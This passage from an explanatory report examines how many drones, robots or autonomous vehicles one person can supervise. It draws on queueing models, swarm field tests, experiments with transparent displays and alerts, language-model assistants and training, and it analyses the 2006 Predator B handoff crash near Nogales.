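With ten drones, the maximum under the basic formula, each drone waits about a minute for help even though the supervisor is idle 17% of the time. This happens because requests arrive at random, sometimes in clusters and sometimes with gaps between them, and the supervisor can't use the gaps to handle requests that haven't arrived yet. With eight drones, the supervisor would be busy about 70% of the time.

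The model still treats the requests as independent, but vehicles in the same place often run into trouble for the same reason. If fog covers the hillside, every search drone may need help within seconds. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a military simulation in which one operator uses aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles to protect an asset from several enemies at once. A coordinated attack would also produce many requests at once.

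In a large fleet, a low average workload can hide this problem. Waymo has reported having about 70 agents to answer questions from about 3,000 driverless taxis. If each taxi sends one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, 25 agents are busy on average. The other 45 are free, so hardly any taxi has to wait.

Now suppose every vehicle asks at once, perhaps because a power failure has put out the traffic lights, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025. The time needed to clear the queue is:

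$$\frac{3{,}000 \times 30}{70} \approx 1{,}286 \text{ seconds}$$

That is about 21 minutes, not counting any new requests. A vehicle in the middle of the queue waits more than ten minutes, possibly while blocking a junction. Yet the burst raises the daily average only from 36% of the agents' time to 37%, so an employer who checked just that average would conclude that the company had plenty of staff.

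If only one vehicle in ten needs help at the same moment, the agents can clear the queue in two to three minutes. Planners therefore need to estimate how many vehicles might need help at once, as well as how often each one normally does.

Cummings and Mitchell saw the same effect with only four aircraft. In the busy session, a few large queues accounted for most of the queueing time among people who used the version with suggestions. These queues occurred late in the session, when several difficult changes of plan coincided.

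### More aircraft and less reliable automation

According to Cummings and Mitchell, earlier simulations found that one operator could control 1 to 12 aircraft, or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. The amount of automation explains part of this variation, since an operator who has to steer one vehicle has much less time for the others.

In a 2002 experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated drones in a search for targets. A decision aid was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for the others, who did not know which version they had. Participants worked manually, approved the aid's proposals, or let it act unless they objected. They performed clearly better when approving its proposals than under either of the other arrangements. But the effects on workload, awareness and trust depended on the combination of conditions, so the experiment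 did not produce one best number of drones.

In 2005, Dixon, Wickens and Chang had 36 licensed pilots fly missions with one simulated drone and with two. The pilots had to navigate, look for targets and monitor the aircraft's systems. An autopilot and spoken or other audible alerts each improved performance. The autopilot also helped pilots find targets because it freed them to look at the video. Both aids were reliable, so the experiment is evidence only for the benefits of reliable automation.

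Software errors become more of a problem as the fleet grows. If each drone's software makes one decision a minute and gets 95% of them right, a supervisor with four drones faces a mistake about every five minutes. A supervisor with 20 drones faces one about every minute and has a fifth as much time to check each decision. A company that wants a larger fleet without letting more mistakes through therefore needs better software as well as more efficient supervisors.

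These experiments had little immediate effect on military practice. In 2012, Bray-Miners and colleagues reported that armed forces still usually needed several people to operate one uncrewed vehicle. They also found that automation, and displays that use sound or touch as well as vision, could offset some of the workload added by more vehicles. But the effects of automation, display and fleet size depended on one another, so a ratio of vehicles to operators found with one combination might not hold with another.

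Researchers had also tested a narrow range of tasks. All 13 systems demonstrated at NATO's 2012 workshop involved moving vehicles or observing things with them. The workshop's evaluator pointed out that supervising weapons, or a convoy of self-driving fuel trucks, might raise different problems. An operator may, for example, be able to manage fewer armed drones than camera drones.

### One commander and about 100 robots

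The largest field test comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that funded the development of robot swarms for use in towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their team tested its swarm in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for training.

The swarm combined small drones with wheeled rovers, most of which cost a few thousand dollars each. Printed tags stood for intelligence, civilians, enemies and explosive devices. The robots searched the town for a high-value target and then tried to secure it. Enemy tags could disable a robot until it returned to a "medic".

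The commander worked in a closed room with a virtual reality headset that showed the robots moving through a three-dimensional model of the town. Adams and colleagues collected workload data from two commanders over 12 shifts. Eight shifts took place at the mock town and, because of rain, four were held in a hotel conference room with only virtual robots.

Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Software used these measurements to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

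The software produced 12,181 usable workload estimates, and 377 of them (3.1%) showed overload. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. The estimates averaged 47, and the commanders' own ratings averaged 33.

These numbers are less precise than they look. No eye tracker would fit under the headset, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload with an average from a model of a different task, supervising a single large drone. A constant value can't rise when the commander has to search a crowded display, so the software may have missed some peaks in workload. The noise meter also failed most of the time. Stress raises heart and breathing rates, which probably made the commanders' physical workload look higher than it was.

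The number of robots was a poor guide to workload. One commander's workload score averaged 52 in a hotel shift with 26 virtual robots and 43 in a shift at the mock town with around 90 real ones. This suggests that workload depended more on what the commander had to do than on the number of robots. It doesn't show that a larger swarm is easier to command, because the shifts differed in many other ways.

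The demonstration for important visitors was the most stressful shift. The team had 91 real robots ready and tried to keep as many as possible moving for the first 35 minutes. The commander launched 74, many of them more than once. Robots blocked one another's paths, and the commander stepped in sooner than usual to move them. During those 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5% in the rest of the shift.

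The longest overload came the next day, while the team was restarting faulty software and the commander was trying to give orders to 30 virtual robots. Later in that shift, the team launched real drones in strong wind, and some of the older ones began falling out of the sky. The commander had time to act, but the display wasn't receiving the drones' positions, so the commander could not start ordering them home until about six minutes after the launch.

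Both commanders said that choosing individual robots was especially tiring. Normally, they could request a task and let the software find suitable robots nearby. When they couldn't rely on the software, one commander recalled, they "were stuck in the mud" and could not attend to anything else. The same commander used the phrase "flying blind" to describe giving orders when the position data was at least half a minute late.

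The commanders controlled the robots by starting parts of a plan prepared before the shift or by calling tactics, such as surveying a building. These tactics resemble the plays in Playbook. The commanders didn't steer the robots, which planned their own paths, tried to resolve blockages, and flew home when their batteries ran low. Adams said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that one person can't physically drive that many vehicles.

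Commanding robots in groups explains how one commander could have 100 robots when Cummings and Mitchell's participants struggled with four. A 30-second command that sends out ten drones together takes only 3 seconds of the commander's time per drone. With a neglect time of 270 seconds, the basic formula would allow ten groups of ten, or 100 drones. The gain disappears when one drone needs individual attention, because solving its problem may take the full 30 seconds. Perkins criticises older fan-out models for covering only interactions between one person and one robot, which makes them unsuitable for swarms.

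*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes another method, in which the user marks the regions that matter most and the robots communicate to divide their time among them. If a robot drops out, the rest can cover its area without a new command. The user's workload then depends on how often the priorities change and hardly at all on the number of robots.

The commander also had a lot of human help, so running 100 robots took more than one person. Other team members watched for safety hazards, replaced batteries, revived drones and looked after the communications equipment. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another account of OFFSET field experiments, lists five human roles. In that team, the "swarm commander" set objectives and a separate "swarm operator" directly commanded the robots.

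The figure of 100 also needs qualification. In the visitors' shift, the commander deployed 103 different robots, but some were virtual and they were not all active at once. Another shift had more than 100 robots under orders at the same time, but all were virtual and could not block one another. The largest real swarm, with 140 robots in the launch area, had two commanders. One thought sharing the job reduced the workload, while the other thought having to keep each other informed increased the workload.

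Adams and colleagues have shown that a trained person can direct a swarm of about this size for hours without constant overload. But both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on it for four years, so the study can't show how well a newly trained soldier or firefighter would do. Adams described the work as a first step and not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

### Three air taxis

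The commander of a swarm can lose several cheap drones and still complete the mission, but every air taxi has to land safely. In July 2026, Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, announced that it and NASA had simulated one supervisor on the ground managing three autonomous aircraft.

*Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes a test that connected Wisk's laboratory in California to a NASA air traffic control simulator. The aircraft flew fixed routes between two airports in the San Francisco Bay Area, alongside conventional traffic. Supervisors talked directly to air traffic controllers, in routine flight and when something went wrong. Researchers measured response times, delays, situation awareness and workload.

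Wisk Aero's *Wisk and NASA Simulate Multi-Aircraft Autonomous Flight Operations in Controlled Airspace* (2026) states that the test "substantiates the feasibility" of one person supervising three aircraft. The announcement does not include the response times and errors that outsiders would need to judge whether this ratio is safe. Wisk also has a commercial interest in the ratio, which could explain why it chose to test three. The aviation news service AIN (2026) reports that the company considers the ratio essential to making air taxis affordable.

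The contingency scenarios matter most. If one person supervises three aircraft and each independently needs help 10% of the time, two or more will need help together for about 100 seconds per hour on average, which might be manageable. But if bad weather closes the airport where all three are due to land, they will all need a new plan at once. The supervisor also can't speak to controllers about two aircraft at the same time, so even short conversations form a queue.

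### Pilots who direct other aircraft

Armed forces also want fighter pilots to direct uncrewed combat aircraft while flying their own. In an October 2025 flight test in Nevada, the pilot of an F-22 fighter used a tablet in the cockpit to command an MQ-20, an uncrewed jet. The test showed that the connection and controls worked with one drone, but it provides little evidence of how many a pilot could direct in combat.

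A pilot who directs drones while flying has less time for them than a supervisor on the ground. If flying and watching for threats take 60% of the pilot's time, and each drone takes 10%, the pilot can direct at most four. An incoming missile might take all of the pilot's attention for the next minute, leaving every drone without supervision when conditions are most dangerous. The number of drones a pilot can direct on a quiet flight is therefore a poor guide to the number that would be safe in combat.

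### What US rules allow

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates most small commercial drones under a rule called Part 107, which allows a remote pilot to operate only one drone at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. A company that wants one person to supervise several must convince the agency that its particular operation is safe.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed another rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version had been under White House review since July and was still there on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline. Part 108 therefore did not yet set a binding ratio of operators to aircraft.

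Much of the public argument has instead been about when crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position should give way to drones. A drone that has to detect and avoid these aircraft may need help more often than one that can expect them to keep clear, which would shorten its neglect time and reduce the number of drones one person can manage.

### What a ratio has to specify

A ratio means little without the task, because the task determines how often each vehicle needs help and for how long. It also requires a fallback that keeps a vehicle safe while it waits. If every vehicle asks at once and each request takes $IT$ seconds, the last of $N$ vehicles waits $(N-1) \times IT$ seconds. If it can wait no longer than $D$ seconds, then:

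$$N \le \frac{D}{IT} + 1$$

The table uses 30-second requests and illustrative waiting times. The last column also applies the basic limit of ten, because the supervisor must still keep up with ordinary requests.

| Vehicle | Longest acceptable wait | Limit if all ask at once | Limit after including ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that can't avoid a collision by itself | 20 s | 1 | 1 |
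| Delivery van stopped in a traffic lane | 2 min | 5 | 5 |
| Search drone that can hover safely | 5 min | 11 | 10 |
| Rover parked in an empty field | 30 min | 61 | 10 |

A safe wait may still be too long for the mission. Ten search drones could hover without danger, but each would wait an average of a minute for attention, which matters if a missing walker is getting cold. If the rescue team wants the average wait to stay below 20 seconds, the queueing model allows only five drones. The team could then state its ratio properly as one supervisor for five drones, each needing 30 seconds of help after every 270 seconds of work and able to hover for five minutes if no help comes.

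## Which displays, alerts and training make takeovers better?

A supervisor of only five drones may not know which one needs help, or why. The most thoroughly tested remedy is a display that shows the reasons for a machine's plan. It usually helps people accept good plans, but often doesn't help them reject bad ones, and it can hinder an operator who is busy with other tasks. There is less evidence for most alerts, summaries and predictive displays, and nobody has established how much training a supervisor needs.

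### Showing what the machine is doing and why

An operator who can't tell what a machine is trying to do may take over when it is working well, or leave it alone when it is failing. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out three levels of information that a display could provide, based on Endsley's three levels of a person's awareness.

| Level | What the display shows | Example from a search drone |
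|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's state, goal and proposed action | Leaving the search line to look at a warm patch |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the limits it took into account | The patch is the size of a person, and the battery allows a four-minute detour |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | A clear view is likely, but fog may block it |

An operator doesn't always need all three. Someone with ten seconds to decide might need only the proposed action and its expected result. Chen and colleagues also did not expect transparency to always raise trust. If a display shows that a drone's camera is unreliable in fog, the supervisor should trust the drone less. The aim is for operators to accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, so a good experiment measures how often they do each.

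*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) compared three displays for participants directing several simulated uninhabited vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Participants had to weigh factors such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage. One display showed only the plans, another added the agent's reasons, and a third also listed its uncertainties, such as not knowing how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The Australian defence research agency DST Group gives the results in a review of five transparency experiments.

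| | Plans only | With reasons | With reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the agent's advice when it was right | about 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected the agent's advice when it was wrong | about 55% | 67% | 81% |

Neither decision time nor workload differed significantly between the displays. Showing the reasons helped with both good and bad advice, while showing the uncertainties helped mainly with bad advice.

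But the agent's supporting information was always accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong. In real machines, the same error can affect both. For example, a drone that misclassifies a frozen lake as solid ground will also report solid ground as a reason to land there.

The value of these displays also depends on how reliable the machine is. If an agent were right 90% of the time, an operator with the accuracy in the last column would choose correctly in about 88% of cases:

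$$0.9 \times 89\% + 0.1 \times 81\% \approx 88\%$$

Accepting every recommendation would do slightly better, at 90%. But operators would probably learn to reject a better agent less often, and one bad plan may be worse than several needless rejections. Still, encouraging people to second-guess a very reliable machine can do more harm than good.

### When explanations don't help

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a similar experiment in which the explanations could be wrong. In 200 missions, 131 students used a decision aid that chose the better of two vehicles 75% of the time. The fuller display showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had counted. If the aid left out rain on a route, for example, its chart had no rain symbol, and a participant could spot the mistake by checking the map.

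With the fuller display, participants accepted more good advice, decided faster and reported a lower workload. But they were no better at rejecting bad advice, and became more inclined to agree with the aid in general. Their trust also rose, although the aid was equally reliable with both displays. Some of that extra trust was deserved, because participants had been rejecting good advice. Even so, the results suggest that an explanation can make people more likely to accept a machine's advice without helping them notice its mistakes.

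Mercado and colleagues may have got a better result because their agent listed accurate doubts, whereas the students had to find the aid's mistakes themselves. A drone's explanation would therefore be more useful beside evidence the supervisor can check, such as the original camera picture.

About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident. These labels had no overall benefit. When confidence was lower, participants rejected more bad advice but also more good advice. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, confidence information made pilots less likely to follow bad advice about ice on an aircraft. But the low-confidence advice in that experiment was much easier to use than advice that is right 60% of the time. It was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting it.

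Explanations also take time to read. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* describes an experiment in which people had either 25 or 12 seconds to judge an aid's advice. Fuller explanations improved their accuracy but did not prevent the harm from having less time.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence against constant explanation in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. They had 24 US Army aviators do four simulated tasks at once, with software that could take over some of the work when it estimated that their workload was too high. The display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions in only some sessions. Showing this information raised the aviators' workload and made them worse at understanding the situation and anticipating what would happen next.

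The aviators also understood the situation much better when handoffs were voluntary than when the software forced them. The best combination was a plain display with voluntary handoffs, and the worst was a transparent display with forced ones. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations on request or only in certain phases of a flight.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments with advice. The students could give their full attention to judging one plan, whereas reading took the aviators' attention away from other tasks. An explanation probably helps most when the operator has to make a decision, and least when it is one more thing to monitor. But the aviators worked on a standard set of laboratory tasks, so the effect might be larger or smaller in a real aircraft.

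Reviews of the research disagree too. DST Group found that giving a machine's reasons generally helped, but adding more information did not reliably help further. In one of the five experiments, giving the reason for a change to a convoy's route reduced wrong acceptances, but adding the age of the report removed the benefit. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

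*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis on ships that avoid collisions automatically, found effects of transparency on awareness and performance, but not on workload. "Transparency" can mean anything from one line of text to a panel of charts, so an average effect may not help a designer much.

### Alerts that name the problem

Explanations are no use to an operator who hasn't noticed that a vehicle needs help, and failing to notice caused the longest delays in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. An alert has to attract attention, identify the vehicle and fault, and show how urgent the fault is. If a failed engine and a minor fault trigger the same tone, as with the alarms at Nogales, the operator has to search the screen before knowing whether to hurry.

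"Drone 3: motor failing, 40 seconds of control left, landing by the stream" is a better alert than "Drone 3: warning" because it gives the fault, the deadline and what the drone will do if nobody answers. The supervisor can then decide whether the stream is a safe place to land without first diagnosing the motor.

Vibration can attract an operator's attention when they are looking elsewhere. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had people monitor self-driving ground and air vehicles for hazards. Participants rated their own awareness higher with vibration, alone or combined with a visual signal, than with a visual signal alone, and vibration did not raise workload. However, vibration might make people feel more alert without giving them much information about the hazard. It is probably best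 used to direct an operator to an on-screen explanation of the fault.

False alarms can undo these benefits. Suppose one drone flight in 100 has a motor fault, and the alarm detects it but also sounds on five of the other 99 flights. Only one alarm in six is then real, and a supervisor may start to ignore them all. Graded alarms deal with this by separating weak signs of a problem from strong ones. In experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in 2014, people who were also doing another task, as most drone supervisors would be, did better with three grades ("ok", "potentially too high" and "too high") than with two.

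An alert can also show the machine's fallback plan. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a vessel that used an AI model to recognise hazards such as a flag marking a diver in the water. The remote operator's display showed the camera view, a map and the vessel's fallback manoeuvre. The researchers interviewed operators about what they needed between receiving an alert and taking control. With only five sessions, the study could help improve the design but did not test whether it made takeovers safer.

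### Catching up on what changed

An operator who returns to a vehicle after helping another one has missed some of what happened. A replay could show the missed events, but replaying a 45-second absence at five times normal speed takes 9 seconds. A drone flying at 15 metres per second travels another 135 metres in that time.

A written summary can be quicker: "Wind has doubled, search line 4 abandoned, turning back in two minutes." But the supervisor sees only the changes the software selected. A sensible design would offer the summary first and let the supervisor replay any part that seems odd. There is little direct evidence on how well either method helps people take over uninhabited vehicles.

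*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* describes a related test of an assistant for operators who used several small drones to watch a simulated wildfire. When something went wrong, the assistant updated the risk to the mission and recommended ways to reduce it. The researchers compared the control station with and without the assistant in simple and complex emergencies, and found no significant differences in performance, workload, awareness or trust. This shows that relevant information doesn't necessarily produce a measurable benefit, though it doesn't prove that such updates are useless.

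### Predictive displays

A predictive display deals with delay, which can make a remote driver correct the same drift twice. The computer knows the vehicle's last reported position $x$, its speed $v$ and the total delay $\tau$. It can therefore estimate where the vehicle will be when a new command reaches it:

$$\hat{x} = x + v\tau$$

For a delivery van moving at 10 metres per second with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the display draws an outline of the van 3 metres ahead of its position in the video. The outline can also reflect commands the operator has already sent. If the operator has just steered right, the outline moves right at once, so the operator can see that a second correction isn't needed.

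The estimate gets worse as the delay grows. If the van starts braking at 3 metres per second squared just after its last report, the formula is wrong by about 14 centimetres after 0.3 seconds and by 1.5 metres after one second. Other people's movements are harder to predict than the van's, and the outline can't show a child who stepped into the road after the camera captured the picture.

*Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) describes how predictive displays have developed from geometric predictions to AI models that generate the expected video. Generated video could make the whole scene look current, but it might also show a convincing empty road when a child is on it. An outline drawn over the delayed video, by contrast, makes it clear which part is a prediction. The paper compares video models and doesn't measure whether people drive better with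 them.

Reducing the effective delay even slightly might matter a lot. In 180 simulated runs reported in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), lane keeping was reliable with a one-way video delay below 150 milliseconds but collapsed at some point between 150 and 225 milliseconds. However, an automatic controller did the steering, and human drivers may not have such a sharp limit because they can slow down or anticipate a bend.

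### One screen for six robots

Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues (2022), in *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions*, addressed several of these problems at once. Their team, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, competed in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, in which robots searched tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves for objects. Only one person could communicate with the robots, and each run lasted 30 to 60 minutes after setup.

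In an earlier round, the operator used two computers and switched between programs to command the robots and check their condition. The new interface, which borrowed ideas from strategy video games, put both tasks on one screen. Each robot had more than 30 sensor and status readings, which the software condensed into a short description and a colour. The indicator flashed red if a robot fell over, ran low on battery or needed help, and one click moved the operator's view to that robot.

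The team also built an assistant called Copilot to manage the roughly 60 tasks involved in preparing a team of four robots. The first version reminded the operator what to do next, but the operator still had to start most tasks and confirm that they had worked. This saved the operator the effort of remembering the tasks but added the effort of using Copilot. The second version did more tasks itself, retried those that failed, and reported a failure only if the retries didn't work. The operator still made decisions such as whether to send a robot into a cave.

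In the best run of the final competition, the operator sent out six robots in 5 minutes and 31 seconds. In the earlier round, each robot had taken more than five and a half minutes on average. At that rate, sending out six robots would have taken over half of a one-hour mission.

The operator also had to check pictures of objects that the robots had tentatively detected. Each check took about 90 seconds with the old system, and the new design aimed for 15. This let the team lower the software's threshold for reporting an object and check nearly six times as many reports in the same total time.

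These are large gains, but Kaufmann and colleagues can't attribute them to the display alone. The automation and the competition course had also changed, and the team did not run a structured test of workload. The times measure how quickly the operator deployed robots, not how quickly or safely the operator took over a robot in trouble.

For part of the final run, the operator went back to the old program because the new screen left out the robots' maps of the dangers around them. The operator did not need these maps while things went well, but they were valuable when a robot behaved unexpectedly. A simplified display therefore needs a quick way to reach the details it leaves out.

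Other interfaces try to make a group of vehicles easier to follow. The Idaho team gave its operators a three-dimensional map, and *FleetScape* (2026) shows a drone fleet on a virtual table that the pilot sees through a headset. Even with this view, pilots' average workload ratings rose from 4.2 on a ten-point scale with 5 drones to 5.8 with 10 and 6.3 with 15. Each drone also completed fewer inspections as the fleet grew, and the drop was larger from 10 to 15 drones than from 5 to 10.

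A more direct remedy is to recommend which vehicle the operator should attend to next. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) reports a test of software that did this, for example by pointing out stuck drones. Operators liked the advice, and it did not noticeably add to their mental load. But an aid can misdirect attention, as the suggestions in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment did.

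### Assistants that use language models

Language models let a supervisor give instructions and receive explanations in ordinary language. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes an assistant that turned an operator's instructions into plans for a group of drones. With the assistant, missions took 463 seconds on average, 64% less than when operators wrote code by hand, and operators reported a lower mental workload.

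The comparison favours the assistant, because few rescue workers would program drones during an emergency. It would be fairer to compare the assistant with a map with clickable waypoints, or with a set of plays. The assistant also did much worse on complex and safety-critical tasks. Newer language models would probably do better, but a supervisor would still most need to catch mistakes in those tasks.

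An assistant can also add work when a plan fails. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) combines a language model with formal rules about the order and timing of events, such as "search the building before leaving the area". Measurements of heart rate and skin conductance suggested that operators were calmer when the robots completed their tasks without help. Stress rose when a sequence of tasks failed and the operator had to consult the language model again. Averaging stress over the whole mission would hide this peak, which comes when a takeover is most likely.

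Some researchers limit what the assistant can do. In the robot experiment in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), a language model monitored the robots' software and summarised any faults for the experimenter, who decided whether to take control. The model was not allowed to change the robots' behaviour, because its summaries might be wrong, and the experimenter could check them against the original logs. These precautions are sensible, but a person can check the logs only if there is time to read them. A drone supervisor with 25 seconds to respond might have to rely on the summary.

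Tests so far show little about how large a fleet one person could manage with such an assistant. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), a survey, found that none of the systems it reviewed had been tested for how different ways of intervening affect operators' mental load as the number of robots grows. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) describes a more recent evaluation with only seven people, who rated their workload and the assistant's reliability. Such ratings can help improve an interface, but a test of takeovers should also include wrong summaries and measure how often operators act on them.

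### How much training is enough?

After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, people with very little training operated robots. They had to learn to open doors and cross rubble with the robots during the emergency, while wearing protective clothing. Chiou and colleagues cite this as a reason to find out in advance how much practice operators need.

Their five-run experiment, which compared human-initiative and mixed control, also measured learning. Each of the 20 participants first had 20 to 25 minutes of training, which introduced the robot's functions one at a time. An experimenter with a lot of practice on the robot provided a standard for comparison.

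| Average time to finish | First run | Fifth run | Experienced operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-initiative control | 291 s | 280 s | 273 s |
| Mixed control | 292 s | 282 s | 272 s |

Participants closed somewhat more than half the gap between themselves and the experienced operator, and were still improving when the experiment ended after about 75 minutes. The five runs took only about 24 minutes of that time. This was too little practice, but the experiment doesn't show how much would be enough. The experienced operator's performance is also an uncertain benchmark, because it comes from one person who drove once in each mode.

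The spread in participants' finishing times shrank more than the average did. The standard deviation fell from 23.8 to 6.1 seconds under human-initiative control and from 12.8 to 5.2 seconds under mixed control. The smaller spread may be the more valuable effect, since a rescue team has to plan for its slowest operator as well as its average one.

The experienced operator also let the robot drive itself only about 60% of the time, compared with almost 80% for participants on their fifth run. Becoming more skilled may therefore mean learning when to drive by hand, as well as trusting the automation more. However, all the collisions in the experiment happened under manual control, so a beginner would be unwise to drive by hand as much.

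Chiou and colleagues recommend introducing skills gradually and, where possible, training people until their performance levels off rather than for a fixed time. They wrote this advice for researchers, but it suits employers too. A rescue team could train each operator until their times stop improving and they can complete several runs without a collision. Training on a more complicated machine, such as a robot arm with six joints, would take longer.

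### Practising for failures

Performing steadily on a familiar course doesn't prepare an operator for a surprise. The Birmingham participants had even practised with the sensor fault they would face, but a drone supervisor may have to take over after months of trouble-free flights and handle a fault they have never seen.

Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that plant operators should take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impractical. Manual practice on a real drone is safest in calm weather, but skill gained then may not be enough for gusts beside a ridge. A simulator can reproduce the gusts and let the supervisor practise taking over while the drone is already tilting. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so operators need to learn general methods of diagnosis as well as responses to particular faults.

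Manzey's finding that people performed worse by hand after using highly automated software supports manual practice. It doesn't show how often people should practise, or whether the benefit lasts. There is little direct evidence on either question for supervisors of drones and robots.

Supervisors also need practice in recognising when the machine is wrong. Feedback about their trust may not be enough. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), feedback meant to help people match their trust to an aid's reliability did not make them more accurate. In a more realistic exercise, the simulated drone would report thin ice as a safe landing site, and the trainer would not warn the supervisor that the session includes a fault. The trainer could then check whether the supervisor looked at the camera picture before approving the landing.

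## Where have handoffs failed with drones and disaster robots?

In the best-documented handoff accident, a drone pilot moved control from one console to another without using the checklist, and had no recorded training in the procedure. Handoffs have also contributed to losses of several other types of drone. The records show fairly well how these handoffs went wrong, but not how often handoffs fail.

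### The crash near Nogales

In 2006, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was using a Predator B drone to watch the southern US border. The aircraft had a 66-foot wingspan and could weigh up to 10,000 pounds. Its manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilots and maintained it. The crew worked at an airfield in Sierra Vista, Arizona, in a control station with two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could move to the second and fly from there.

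Each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on the console's current role, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007).

| Lever position | When the console flies the drone | When the console runs the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
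| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. Before flying from that console, a pilot had to push it forward.

The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes problems that began before take-off on 24 April. A technician could not connect the first console to the drone, and the manufacturer's support staff had never seen the fault. They suggested swapping the main processor cards between the two consoles. Both consoles then connected, and the drone took off almost two hours late.

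The pilot in the accident flew from 7 to 9 pm and, after a normal briefing, took over again at 3 am. Soon afterwards, the lower screen on the first console went blank, then came back with frozen data. The technician advised switching to the second console. The pilot phoned an instructor in a hangar across the ramp, and the technician repeated the advice.

The checklist required the pilot to match the second console's levers to the first's before switching, with a pilot in each seat ready to switch back. Under CBP's procedures, the technician should have acted as co-pilot. The pilot switched without matching the levers or having anyone in the other seat, and later told investigators about being in a "hurry".

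| Time on 25 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:32:57 | Control moves to the second console |
| 3:32:58 | The data show its lever in the "stop" position |
| 3:33:01 | An engine-failure warning appears on a lower display |
| 3:35:03 | The station loses all data and video from the drone |
| About 3:50 | The drone crashes |

The pilot noticed the drone was losing height but did not know why. The main display on the second console was not showing engine data, because camera operators don't need it. The warning was on a lower display, among several other highlighted messages not sorted by importance. An alarm sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant the drone had lost its satellite link.

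The drone had lost its satellite link because its engine had stopped. Running on its battery, it shut down several systems to save electricity, including the satellite link and the transponder, which reports the aircraft's identity and altitude to air traffic control. The technician had noticed the lost link and mistaken it for the whole problem.

The crew also believed that the second console had frozen, but it was working, according to the recorded data. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis. Instead, the technician switched off the ground equipment that communicated with the drone, to make it start its lost-link routine. This probably ended the data at 3:35:03. If so, the crew had about two minutes in which pushing one lever forward could have let them restart the engine.

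The drone started the routine but could not climb without an engine. It descended until terrain blocked the radio signal, and the satellite link that might have served as a backup was off. The instructor arrived shortly after the technician had cut the connection and saw that the controls were in the wrong positions. Attempts to reconnect from the main station and a mobile one failed.

The drone glided for about 17 minutes after the engine stopped and crashed within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

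### Probable cause and design

The NTSB named two probable causes. The pilot had not used the checklist, and no instructor was in the control station, although CBP had approved the pilot to fly only with an instructor present. The NTSB also listed three contributing factors: repeated, unresolved console failures, inadequate maintenance procedures by the manufacturer, and inadequate oversight by CBP.

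That statement leaves out the lever's double function, the missing engine data and the single warning tone. But the NTSB discussed all three in its letter to CBP, and its first two recommendations were to prevent accidental engine shutdowns and improve the warnings. The probable cause therefore covers only part of what needed fixing, because the design had made it easy for the pilot to stop the engine by mistake and hard to recognise the mistake.

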